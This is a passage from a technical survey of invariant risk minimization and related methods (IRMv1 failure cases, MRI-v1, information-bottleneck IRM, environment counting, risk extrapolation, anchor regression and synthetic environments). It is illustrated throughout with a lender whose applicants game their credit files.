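Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when this happens. Write the score as $pX_1+qX_2$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of $X_1Y$ and $X_2Y$. Here $a$ is 0.8 in every environment, while $b$ varies. The gradient is zero when

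$$p^2+q^2+2pq\,ab = pa+qb.$$

If this holds for two different values of $b$, the terms that contain $b$ must balance separately from the rest, which gives $2pqa=q$ and $p^2+q^2=pa$. One solution is $q=0$ and $p=a$, the truly invariant score $0.8X_1$. (The score that is always zero also passes.) But if $q$ is not zero, then

$$p=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad q=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

which is 0.625 and $\pm0.33$ here. These extra solutions exist only if $a^2$ is above one half, so shape must be wrong less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). That is why the problem didn't appear in the original experiment, where shape was wrong 25% of the time.

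The extra solutions satisfy the equation for every value of $b$, so adding more environments of this kind doesn't remove them. Training then leads to the solution with the lowest training loss, which is the one with $q=0.33$ as long as colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time in training. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because the IRMv1 solution moves steadily from ERM to the linear form and relies more on colour as $\lambda$ grows.

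Kamath and colleagues also trained real networks on coloured digits with the same error rates. When colour flipped, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the favourable case but did about as badly as ERM in the unfavourable one. The failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

### Predictors that are invariant only on the training data

A flexible network can also pass the test by treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training environments and every feature for other inputs. When the data have many dimensions, almost all training inputs fall in the familiar region, so the penalty is tiny and the predictor looks almost identical to the invariant one. In a sufficiently distant environment, almost every input falls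 outside that region and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable correlations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong nearly every time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it, and Kamath and colleagues note that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap.

Overfitting is a more ordinary way for a large network to satisfy the penalty. If the network reproduces every training label exactly, its error is zero in each environment, so no rescaling can reduce it. The gradient is then zero whether the network uses shape, colour or memorised details of each image.

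Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that this problem goes beyond IRMv1. They consider two environments with one stable signal and one unstable signal, in data with many more dimensions than training examples. For suitable strengths of the two signals, any method that produces a linear classifier that gets every training example right with some margin will, with at least 99% probability, produce one that does no better than a coin toss in the worst environment. Some classifier fits all the data using only the stable signal, but no method can reliably identify it from the data. This is a problem for designers who use large neural networks, because fitting the training data perfectly usually does little harm when the test data come from the same distribution. Wald and colleagues also give a two-stage method that comes close to invariance in the same setting without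 fitting every example.

### Small samples and loss of accuracy

With finite samples, the strict form of IRM has the opposite problem and may reject every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30%. They then shift these rates by up to half a percentage point, as sampling might. After the shift, no useful predictor satisfies the linear constraint exactly, and the only predictor that does always outputs zero. The IRMv1 solution hardly changes when $\lambda$ is moderate, but above a certain $\lambda$ it abruptly becomes the zero predictor too.

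One remedy is to let the constraint hold approximately. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows that, when the exact constraint would give the right answer, a small tolerance $\epsilon$ keeps the solution within a distance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of that answer. IRM can also have lower error than ERM on small samples. In one of the paper's simulated regression tasks, the error in the estimated model with 50 samples was 1.13 for IRM and 1.81 for ERM. With 1,000 samples, it was 0.61 for IRM and 0.76 for ERM.

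IRM may select an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments, because such a predictor can be more accurate in some environments than in others. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values $-1$, 0 and $+1$. In every environment, the average target is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so both scores are invariant. $X_1$ is zero a third of the time in every environment, which gives its score a loss of 0.47. $X_2$ is zero less often in the training environments, so its score has a slightly lower loss there and IRM selects it. But in other environments $X_2$ is almost always zero, which doesn't help predict the target, and the loss approaches 0.5. A lender would face a similar problem if a reliable record became useless because most applicants found a way to have no record. The lender would have done better with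 the score that had a slightly higher training loss, even though nobody was faking a good record.

### Repairs to the objective

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, address the gap between IRM and its linear form. They reverse the condition and require the average *score* given the *target* to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $E[\Phi Y]$ be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem this average is $pa+qb$, which can be the same for different values of $b$ only if $q$ is zero, so the extra solutions disappear.

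Huh and Baidya tested this on coloured digits. Shape indicated the wrong label 10% of the time, while colour did so 0% and 20% of the time in training and 90% in the test. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is 0.69 for a network that ignores its input. IRMv1 trained in the usual way also scored 0.69, because it had collapsed to the zero answer. A better optimisation technique, which adjusts the penalty during training, lowered its loss to 0.47. With the same technique, MRI-v1 reached 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a network trained on data where colour carried no information. Accuracy was almost equal, at 91% for IRMv1 and 90% for MRI-v1, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in loss.

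The new condition has a serious drawback for proxies. It assumes that the target and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, but improvement changes both. In the lender's example, $E[X_1Y]$ is 1 in region 1 and 4 in region 2, so MRI-v1 rejects income. The only linear scores that pass are multiples of $X_2-X_1$. The most accurate of these, about $0.29(X_2-X_1)$, rewards applicants for padding their credit files and penalises them for earning more.

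Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, address a different failure, which occurs when the invariant features contain all the input's information about the target. Suppose that in training a stable feature $s$ and an unstable feature $u$ are each 0 or 1, and that $s$ always equals the target while $u$ usually equals $s$. The rule "predict 1 if $2s+u$ is above 1.5" makes no training mistakes, however often $u$ differs from $s$. It is therefore optimal in every environment and satisfies IRM's constraint, and adding more environments of the same kind does not rule it out. But if an optimiser can raise $u$ to 2, the rule predicts 1 even when $s$ is 0.

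Their repair, *information-bottleneck IRM*, adds a third term to IRMv1 that penalises the variance of the score. Among equally accurate scores, this favours the one with the least unnecessary information, which here means dropping $u$. The extra term can't replace the invariance penalty, because an effect that people can fake may be simpler than the true causes, and a preference for simplicity would then select it. The guarantee also requires the stable features to stay within the range seen in training. For classification problems in which the stable features leave a gap between the two classes, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no method can offer a guarantee outside that range.

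In a simulated task of this kind with three environments, IRMv1 was wrong 45% of the time and information-bottleneck IRM was almost never wrong. With six environments, the error rate of information-bottleneck IRM rose to 43%, while ERM with the same variance term was wrong 2% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help when the combined method does worse, but a designer usually doesn't know in advance which of the two penalties needs more weight.

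Several other repairs address training and overfitting. Bayesian IRM allows for uncertainty about the best classifier when data are scarce, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares it with other variants. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) finds that training on large batches can trap IRM in poor solutions. It also proposes a new algorithm that produces one predictor without first training a separate one for each environment. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) extrapolates the penalty to simulate a wider range of environments.

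Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training instead of fixing it. They build on earlier work that interprets IRM's penalty as a *total variation*, a measure of how much the error changes as the classifier varies. One set of parameters adjusts the predictor to reduce the total loss, and another adjusts the weight to make the penalty as large as possible. This is meant to compensate for an inflexible penalty and for training environments that are too similar, and it outperformed the fixed-weight version in most of their experiments. But learning $\lambda$ wouldn't fix IRMv1 in the unfavourable two-bit case, because the score that depends on colour has a gradient of exactly zero in every environment, so its penalty is zero whatever the weight.

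## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

Even a perfect training objective can rule out a feature only if that feature's relationship with the target changes somewhere in the data. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified", because a designer has only some of the possible environments and only a limited number of examples from each. More examples can't make up for missing environments, so it helps to ask first how many environments would be enough if examples were unlimited.

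### Counting environments in a linear model

Rosenfeld and colleagues answer this question for a simple model. The target $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Some features are invariant, here meaning that they have the same normal distribution given the target in every environment. The others are unstable. Their mean in environment $e$ is $\mu_e$ when $Y$ is $+1$ and $-\mu_e$ when $Y$ is $-1$, and $\mu_e$ differs between environments. The designer sees only a mixture of these features and has to learn which combinations to use.

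Let $d_e$ be the number of unstable dimensions. If the mixture is linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, except in some degenerate cases. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, IRM generally selects a predictor that uses unstable features, because one exists that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

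Suppose a lender has one invariant feature, with mean 1 for applicants who will repay and $-1$ for those who won't, and two unstable features, which are entries in the credit file. All three have independent noise with variance 1, and half of the applicants repay. Only the first entry is informative in region 1, where $\mu_e$ is $(2,0)$, and only the second in region 2, where it is $(0,2)$. Neither entry looks invariant on its own, but their sum does, because in both regions it has mean 2 for people who repay and $-2$ for people who default, with variance 2 in each group. The table shows how often each predictor is right in these two regions and in a third, where $\mu_e$ is $(-1,-1)$, perhaps because people who expect to default pad both entries.

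| Predictor | Region 1: $(2,0)$ | Region 2: $(0,2)$ | Region 3: $(-1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the two entries | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| Invariant feature plus the sum | 96% | 96% | 28% |

If the lender trains on regions 1 and 2, IRM selects the last predictor. Adding region 3 to the training data rules it out. If the two entries have weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, the weighted score looks invariant only when its mean for people who repay is the same in every training region, because the noise is the same everywhere. Regions 1 and 2 require $2p_1 = 2p_2$, so the sum of the two entries still looks invariant. Region 3 also requires $2p_1 = -p_1 - p_2$, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are zero. Each environment after the first adds one equation, so it takes $d_e + 1$ environments to eliminate $d_e$ unstable dimensions.

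The extra equation must not follow from the existing ones. If the third region had mean $(1,1)$, it would require $2p_1 = p_1 + p_2$, which the sum already satisfies. The lender would then have three environments and still choose the wrong predictor. The point $(1,1)$ lies on the line through the other two means, which is one of the degenerate cases that the theorem excludes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six unstable dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the unstable ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed when those correlations reversed. With seven or more, it did far better. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

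The original IRM theorem requires more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the number at about $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the number of independent features the representation keeps. The environments must also be in "general position", meaning that each adds new information. Their experiment would need about nine. Photographs with thousands of pixels could need thousands, even if only a few features of the scene are unstable.

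### Why no such count exists for flexible predictors

In the nonlinear case, adding environments doesn't eliminate dimensions one by one. As discussed under IRM, a flexible predictor can ignore the unstable features on familiar inputs and use them on unfamiliar ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues' bounds show how hard this is to detect.

With 100 unstable dimensions and noise of variance 1 in each, a typical example lies about 10 units from its environment's mean, and at most about 4 in a million lie more than 14 units away. A predictor that ignores the unstable features within 14 units of a training mean, and copies ERM elsewhere, is therefore invariant on almost all the training data. Its IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples beyond 14 units.

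In a distant new environment where the unstable correlations are strongly reversed, this predictor can be wrong about 97% of the time. Each additional training environment only somewhat widens the range of familiar environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the training environments covered the whole range of future ones, but ERM should then do just as well.

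### When two environments can be enough

Fewer environments may be enough if the designer knows how they are related. Kamath and colleagues study families of environments that depend on a parameter, such as the error rate of colour in the two-bit problem. Suppose the probabilities are *analytic* functions of that parameter, which means their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family.

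For any representation, the average target either stays the same across the whole family of environments or differs between almost every pair of them. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so there are only finitely many representations to rule out.

This doesn't contradict the threshold of $d_e + 1$. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and some combination will usually suit the particular environments in the data, as the sum suited regions 1 and 2. For continuous inputs, Kamath and colleagues' proof requires a whole range of training environments instead of two. It also requires a whole range for the linear form of IRM, even with finitely many inputs.

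Ordinary continuity is too weak an assumption. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family in which observing all of the infinitely many environments in the first quarter of the range isn't enough to identify what is invariant in the rest, because the relationship changes direction later. Gaming could plausibly behave like this. If padding a credit file has a fixed cost, applicants may not do it until the reward exceeds that cost. Data from the period of small rewards would give no information about how applicants behave once rewards are larger.

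### Comparing more than the best classifier

IRM requires only that the same classifier be best in every environment. A designer can rule out more features by comparing their whole distributions. In the lender's example, suppose the noise in the two entries is uncorrelated in region 1 but has a correlation of 0.5 in region 2. The sum of the entries then has variance 2 in region 1 and 3 in region 2, so a method that requires a score's mean and variance, given the target, to match across regions rejects the sum. No other combination of the two entries has matching means, so two regions are enough to rule out every combination.

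IRM still wrongly accepts a score of about 0.64 times the first entry plus 0.93 times the second. The mean and variance of this score change in proportion, so the best classifier stays the same.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that matching distributions can reduce the number of environments needed to about $\log d_e$, assuming that the covariances of the unstable features vary randomly between environments. Under the same assumption, ERM and IRM can still fail with $d_e$ environments or fewer. In each round, their method takes a fresh group of environments, keeps as many combinations of features as it can match across them, and discards the rest. A combination of unstable features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

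Other methods look directly for combinations of features that stay the same across environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) gives one method that uses means and needs a number of environments proportional to $d_e$, and another that uses covariances and needs only a constant number. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the approach to targets with several categories, each of which provides its own comparison. With 100 unstable dimensions, 11 environments are enough for a target with ten categories, compared with 101 for a numerical target.

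Matching distributions has the same drawback as MRI-v1 when a proxy is supposed to reward improvement, because it would reject income in the two-region example used for ICP. Matching distributions is better suited to effects of the target that nobody can fake.

### Different enough, but not too different

For a designer who works with named variables, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) separates two conditions that people often combine by asking for "sufficiently diverse" environments. Ruling out sets of variables that contain an effect of the target requires an environment that changes how that effect comes about. Ruling out sets that omit a cause requires an environment that changes that cause. Either condition can hold without the other. In the lender's earlier data, when only income changed, the gameable credit file looked invariant, and when only the credit file changed,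 even the empty set looked invariant.

If both conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the target's parents and none of its effects. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions and also requires that unstable predictors not exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one.

A lender may not want both conditions to hold in full. If every effect of repayment ability varies, the lender loses its own repayment record $X_3$ as well as the credit file $X_2$, although applicants can fake only the credit file. The stable blanket would keep $X_3$. The lender would do better to look for environments that differ in how $X_2$ arises but not in how $X_3$ does.

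Larger changes are not always more informative. Patel notes that a large shift in one parent can push the target into a range where its other parents no longer matter. If a boom raises incomes so much that almost everyone repays, data from that period are of little use for studying any other cause of repayment.

Environments also need to overlap. Suppose everyone in one region earns less than $40,000 and everyone in the other earns more than $60,000. No applicant has a counterpart with the same income in the other region, so any set that includes income passes trivially, even if it also includes the gameable credit file. A designer could compare the regions by assuming a straight-line relationship, but the result would depend on that assumption. The same problem affects IRM. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that IRM can have an advantage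 over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

### Limited data from each environment

With limited data, environments have to differ by more than a little. If the third region in the lender's example had mean $(1.1, 1.1)$, the sum would have mean 2.2 there for people who repay, compared with 2 elsewhere. Unlimited data would rule the sum out, but the lender would need about 800 applicants in each of two regions to detect the difference 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level. If the difference were half as large, the lender would need about 3,100 in each.

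Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, find the same pattern in a more general linear model with $d$ features, $k$ of them invariant. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the unstable features shift between them. Doubling the size of the shifts therefore saves as much data per environment as having four times as many environments. The formula also assumes that the shifts cover every unstable direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same count as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model.

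In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% in the more diverse setting, but ERM's rose from 68% to 84%. That setting also weakened the link between birds and backgrounds, which probably made the task easier for any method.

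Having enough data may not be sufficient to find the invariant feature. Assuming a related search problem is hard, there are cases where two environments identify the feature and an exhaustive search would find it, but no efficient algorithm can.

### Guarantees for randomly drawn environments

A designer might settle for a proxy that works in most new environments, without identifying the invariant features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study how many training environments this takes when the training and future environments are drawn at random from the same population. They choose the predictor with the lowest error in its worst training environment. Ordinary training can give a bad result here because it minimizes average error. It would select a predictor that is always right in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time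 in the others, for an average error of 25%, over one that is wrong 30% of the time everywhere.

The bound depends on a number $D$, the size of the largest group of environments such that, however the group is divided in two, some available predictor does well on one part and badly on the other. With $n$ training environments, the share of future environments in which the error exceeds a chosen limit is at most about $D/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% therefore takes roughly ten times as many environments. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general.

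The designer also needs enough data from each environment. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement that falls as the number of environments grows, but never below a fixed minimum. Zheng's bound on the error in new environments includes their distance from the old ones, which the designer can't measure in advance. Dwork and colleagues avoid that term by assuming that environments are drawn at random, which is false if an optimiser chooses the next one.

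### What a designer can check

The designer can check some of these conditions from the data. In a linear problem, the designer can compute the average of each feature given the target in every environment, then look for combinations whose average never changes. Regions 1 and 2 leave two independent combinations, the invariant feature and the sum of the two entries. Adding region 3 leaves only the invariant feature. If a new environment reduces the number of independent combinations, the earlier environments weren't enough. If the number stays the same, the designer may already have enough environments, or the new one may be like the one at $(1,1)$.

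*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) assigns a probability to each candidate set of features, which shows when more than one set remains plausible. In its examples, two sets are plausible with two environments, and adding a third environment leaves only one. The remaining set is sometimes the larger and sometimes the smaller, so neither is a safe default while both are plausible.

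Zhou and colleagues suggest a quicker check, which measures how much each feature's correlation with the target varies between environments. This can mislead a designer who looks only at individual features. In the lender's example, each entry has a correlation of 0.89 with repayment in one region and zero in the other, which suggests very diverse environments, but the sum of the entries has a correlation of 0.82 in both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their theory uses a measure that covers all directions.

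*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two additional environments can be enough to identify the whole causal graph if every noise term shifts. It also shows that a designer can detect from the data when some noise terms did not shift.

The tests also need checking. Patel tried two natural designs for an invariance test, each meant to wrongly reject invariant sets only 5% of the time. One rejected them 49% of the time and the other always did. Even the best design Patel found rejected them too often. A designer who finds that every set fails should therefore try the test on simulated data with a known invariant set before concluding that the environments are the problem.

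None of these checks shows how many unstable dimensions there are. A variable that people could fake, but have not yet had a reason to, looks the same in every environment, so the designer can't tell from the data that it is unstable. To decide whether it could change later, the designer needs to know how people produce it and how much effort or money they would need to alter it.

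## Extending robustness beyond the observed environments: risk extrapolation and synthetic environments

An optimiser may push a variable much further than it ever moved in the designer's data. Suppose a lender has records from two regions, one where 10% of applicants pad their credit files and one where 20% do. Once the lender publishes a formula that uses the file, far more than 20% of applicants may pad theirs. The lender can prepare for this by treating the difference between the regions as a smaller version of the change that may follow.

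The lender can choose between two models. Model A uses the credit file and has an average error of 0.2 in the first region and 0.3 in the second. Model B ignores the file and has an error of 0.35 in both. ERM selects A because its mean error is lower, at 0.25. Training for the worst observed region also selects A, whose worst error is 0.3. But A's error rises by 0.1 for each additional 10% of applicants who pad their files. If the regions are otherwise alike and new padders behave like the existing ones, the models have equal error when 25% of applicants pad, and A's error reaches 1.1 when everyone does, while B's stays at 0.35.

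### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* turns this calculation into a training objective. The *risk* $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Worst-case training, also known as robust optimisation, minimises the largest risk over all mixtures of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment a weight of at least zero, so here it always has between 10% and 20% padders. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) lets the weights fall to a negative minimum $w_{\min}$, though they must still add up to 1. The weighted sum of the risks is then largest when every environment except the worst has the minimum weight, so MM-REx minimises

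$$(1-m\,w_{\min})\,R_{\text{worst}}+w_{\min}\,(R_1+\dots+R_m),$$

where $m$ is the number of environments and $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the largest risk. With a minimum of $-1$, the second region can have weight 2 and the first weight $-1$. That combination stands for a region with $2\times20\%-10\%=30\%$ padders.

| Minimum weight | Padders in A's worst case | Objective for A | Objective for B |
|---|---|---|---|
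| 0 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| $-0.5$ | 25% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $-1$ | 30% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| $-8$ | 100% | 1.10 | 0.35 |

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) is a simpler version that penalises differences between the risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

At $\beta=0$ this is ERM. Model A's risks have a variance of 0.0025, so V-REx switches to B once $\beta$ exceeds 80. As $\beta$ grows, or as $w_{\min}$ becomes more negative, each version comes closer to requiring exactly equal risks. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable in training.

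Geometrically, each environment is a point in a space with one dimension for every possible combination of inputs and target. Three environments form a triangle, and their mixtures fill it. MM-REx covers a larger triangle in the same plane. A model's risk changes linearly across that plane, so its graph is a flat, possibly tilted surface. Both versions favour models whose surface is nearly level, because their risk changes little further out. This can mean accepting a higher error in every training environment, as with model B. Neither version constrains the risk off the plane.

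### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify the causes of the target. In a linear model with normal noise, the only linear formula with the same squared error in every environment is the causal one, if the environments include three experiments on each variable other than the target, each fixing that variable at a different value. The result also requires that the designer has recorded all the target's causes, that no experiment changes the target's equation, and that the target is equally noisy at every value of its causes.

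The running example shows why two experiments may not be enough. The formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ averages income, $X_1$, and the credit file, $X_2$. Fixing everyone's $X_2$ at $x$ gives a squared error of $1.25+x^2/4$. The error is 2.25 at both $x=2$ and $x=-2$, so the risks match even though the formula uses an effect that applicants can fake. A third experiment at $x=0$ gives 1.25, which shows that the risk does change with $x$. The error is always a quadratic function of $x$, which can take the same value at most twice.

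ICP needs only one experiment per variable for its corresponding result because it compares whole error distributions. This comparison would reveal that the formula is too high by 1 on average in the first experiment and too low by 1 in the second. A second theorem of Krueger and colleagues covers nonlinear models, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. A lender with records from a few regions is far from meeting either condition.

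### Impossible environments and unequal noise

Some of the environments that MM-REx covers can't exist. With a minimum weight of $-2$, one combination of the lender's regions has 40% padders, but the opposite combination has $-10\%$. This doesn't distort the comparison between A and B, because A's worst case is the combination with more padding. It would distort the choice if a model did worse when fewer people padded.

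The problem is harder to avoid with several variables, because one minimum weight determines how far all their ranges extend. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and four training environments. The first feature is present in 40% or 60% of cases and the second in 10% or 90%. A minimum weight of $-0.5$ extends the first range to between 20% and 80%, which is reasonable, but extends the second to between $-70\%$ and 170%. A designer who wants to prepare for large changes in a variable that has varied little therefore has to include impossible values of one that has varied a lot.

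Unequal noise can lead REx to choose the wrong variable. Suppose luck affects repayment more in the second region, so the variance of $N_Y$ is 1 in the first region and 4 in the second, while everything else is the same. The causal formula $X_1$ then has errors of 1 and 4, and REx penalizes the gap as instability. The formula $X_2$ has an error of 1 in both regions, because the credit file also reflects the luck. With a large enough penalty, REx selects the credit file alone, and each unit of padding raises the score by one unit.

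The lender's case violates REx's assumptions because the target's own equation has changed, but a designer may not know this. IRM tolerates such changes in noise, as the comparison with ICP showed. In simulations where the target's noise varied, the average squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline for each environment's difficulty before comparing risks, but this didn't solve the problem.

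### How well risk extrapolation works

REx does well when the test continues a change already present in training. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) trains neural networks to predict how much energy a block of material stores when stretched. Each block contains a stiff handwritten digit in a soft background. The digit's stiffness was 100 or 90 in training and much lower in the tests. The table gives the root mean squared error of a convolutional network. For scale, the target's standard deviation in training was 46.

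| Digit stiffness in the test | 75 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.5 | 35.8 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| REx | 8.8 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |

Yuan and colleagues chose all the settings using only the training environments, so this is a fair test of extrapolation. But REx wasn't always the best method. IRM had the lowest errors with a simpler network, and a method that equalises the gradients of the risks did best when the blocks contained letters.

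Krueger and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated robots. They added misleading copies of some measurements to the robots' observations, scaled by 1 and 2 in training and by 3 in the test, and REx outperformed both ERM and IRM. On the original coloured digits, V-REx and IRM were about equally accurate. When the training environments also differed in how common each kind of input was, V-REx did better than IRM but was very sensitive to its settings. Under strong imbalances, IRM did not beat chance with any of 340 random settings, while REx did with between 2% and 24% of them, depending on the type of imbalance. The timing of REx's penalty also matters, because a large network that has begun to memorise its training data satisfies it as easily as IRM's.

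On four standard image datasets where the test environment doesn't simply extend the training ones, V-REx's accuracy was within a percentage point of ERM's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

### Anchor regression

In linear models, a designer can choose the strength of the shift to withstand and get an exact guarantee. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use *anchors*, which are variables that nothing else in the model influences, such as the region or the date. Let $P_A$ pick out the part of a quantity that a linear regression on the anchors $A$ predicts. The method chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

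$$E\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big],$$

where $I$ leaves a quantity unchanged. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) writes the same objective as the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the part of the error that the anchors predict. At $\gamma=1$ the penalty disappears and this is ordinary regression.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest squared error under shifts up to a certain strength in the directions the anchors move the system. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), $\gamma=5$ protects against shifts up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, times as large as those in the data.

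This addresses a problem with ordinary regression, which gives the credit file a weight of $1/(2+V)$ if the file's average shifts between regions with variance $V$. With the region as the anchor, the weight becomes

$$\frac{1}{2+\gamma V}.$$

For $V=1$, it falls from 0.33 at $\gamma=1$ to 0.14 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=100$, so the lender can prepare for severe gaming without having seen any.

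A larger $\gamma$ costs accuracy when shifts turn out to be small. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable $H$ that influences both $X$ and the target, as family wealth did in the lender's case:

$$X:=A+H+N_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+N_Y.$$

The anchor is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and the other terms are standard normal. The best coefficient on $X$ is $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. The table gives the squared errors that follow from these equations when $X$ shifts by a fixed amount.

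| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| True causal effect | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anchor regression performs better than the causal coefficient for any shift below about 3.46. The designer therefore has to guess how large a shift the optimiser will cause, because the data can't be used to determine it.

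The causal coefficient isn't always the safest choice, even against large shifts. In another example, the shift affects the hidden variable, as a property boom might raise family wealth. The causal formula then does worse than ordinary regression at every shift strength, and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ performs best against medium and large shifts. Anchor regression can handle such cases because it allows the anchors to influence hidden variables or the target.

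Later work covers a wider class of shifts. The DRIG method also handles changes in the amount of noise, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a guarantee for unseen environments whose variances and covariances stay within limits set by the training data.

### Making new environments

A designer can also alter the training data to resemble data from new environments. Anchor regression is an example, since it gives the same answer as ordinary regression on data in which the part of each variable that the anchors predict is multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) uses this kind of rescaling to produce extra training examples. The rescaling can enlarge differences that the anchors predict, but it leaves everything else unchanged.

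Cao and Chen (2024), in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, do something similar for images. They summarise each collection of images by the mean and spread of its colour channels. Averaging these summaries gives interpolated environments, and running the averaging backwards gives extrapolated ones. For example, if two collections have average brightness 0.4 and 0.5, an extrapolated environment has average brightness 0.6, because 0.5 is halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. They then adjust existing images to match the new mean and spread, keeping the labels.

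They tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. ERM's average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.5% with interpolated environments, and to 84.8% when they added extrapolated ones. Most of this gain came from interpolating between the known styles. On a collection of household objects, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 63.8% with interpolated environments and to 64.6% with both kinds.

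The method can change the overall colour, brightness and contrast of a collection, but it can't give an object a new shape or put a cow on a beach. It also changes every image in a collection in the same way, so if the greener images are mostly of cows, they will still be mostly of cows afterwards. For a lender, this would be like padding everyone's credit file by the same amount, when the lasting damage comes from some people padding theirs more than others.

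*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis) applies the two forms of REx to IRM's penalty instead of to the risks. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, so the penalty for a mixture of environments isn't the same mixture of their penalties. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's gradient before averaging, which makes extrapolation possible.

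They tested this on simulated data with five causes and five effects of the target. When the noise levels in the two training environments were 0.2 and 1, the minimax form reduced the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With levels of 0.2 and 0.6, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, so the method helped less when the environments were more alike. Across four image collections, the variance form raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while the minimax form lowered it slightly. On the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, plain ERM had the highest accuracy, at 76.7%, compared with 75.9% for the better of the two forms.

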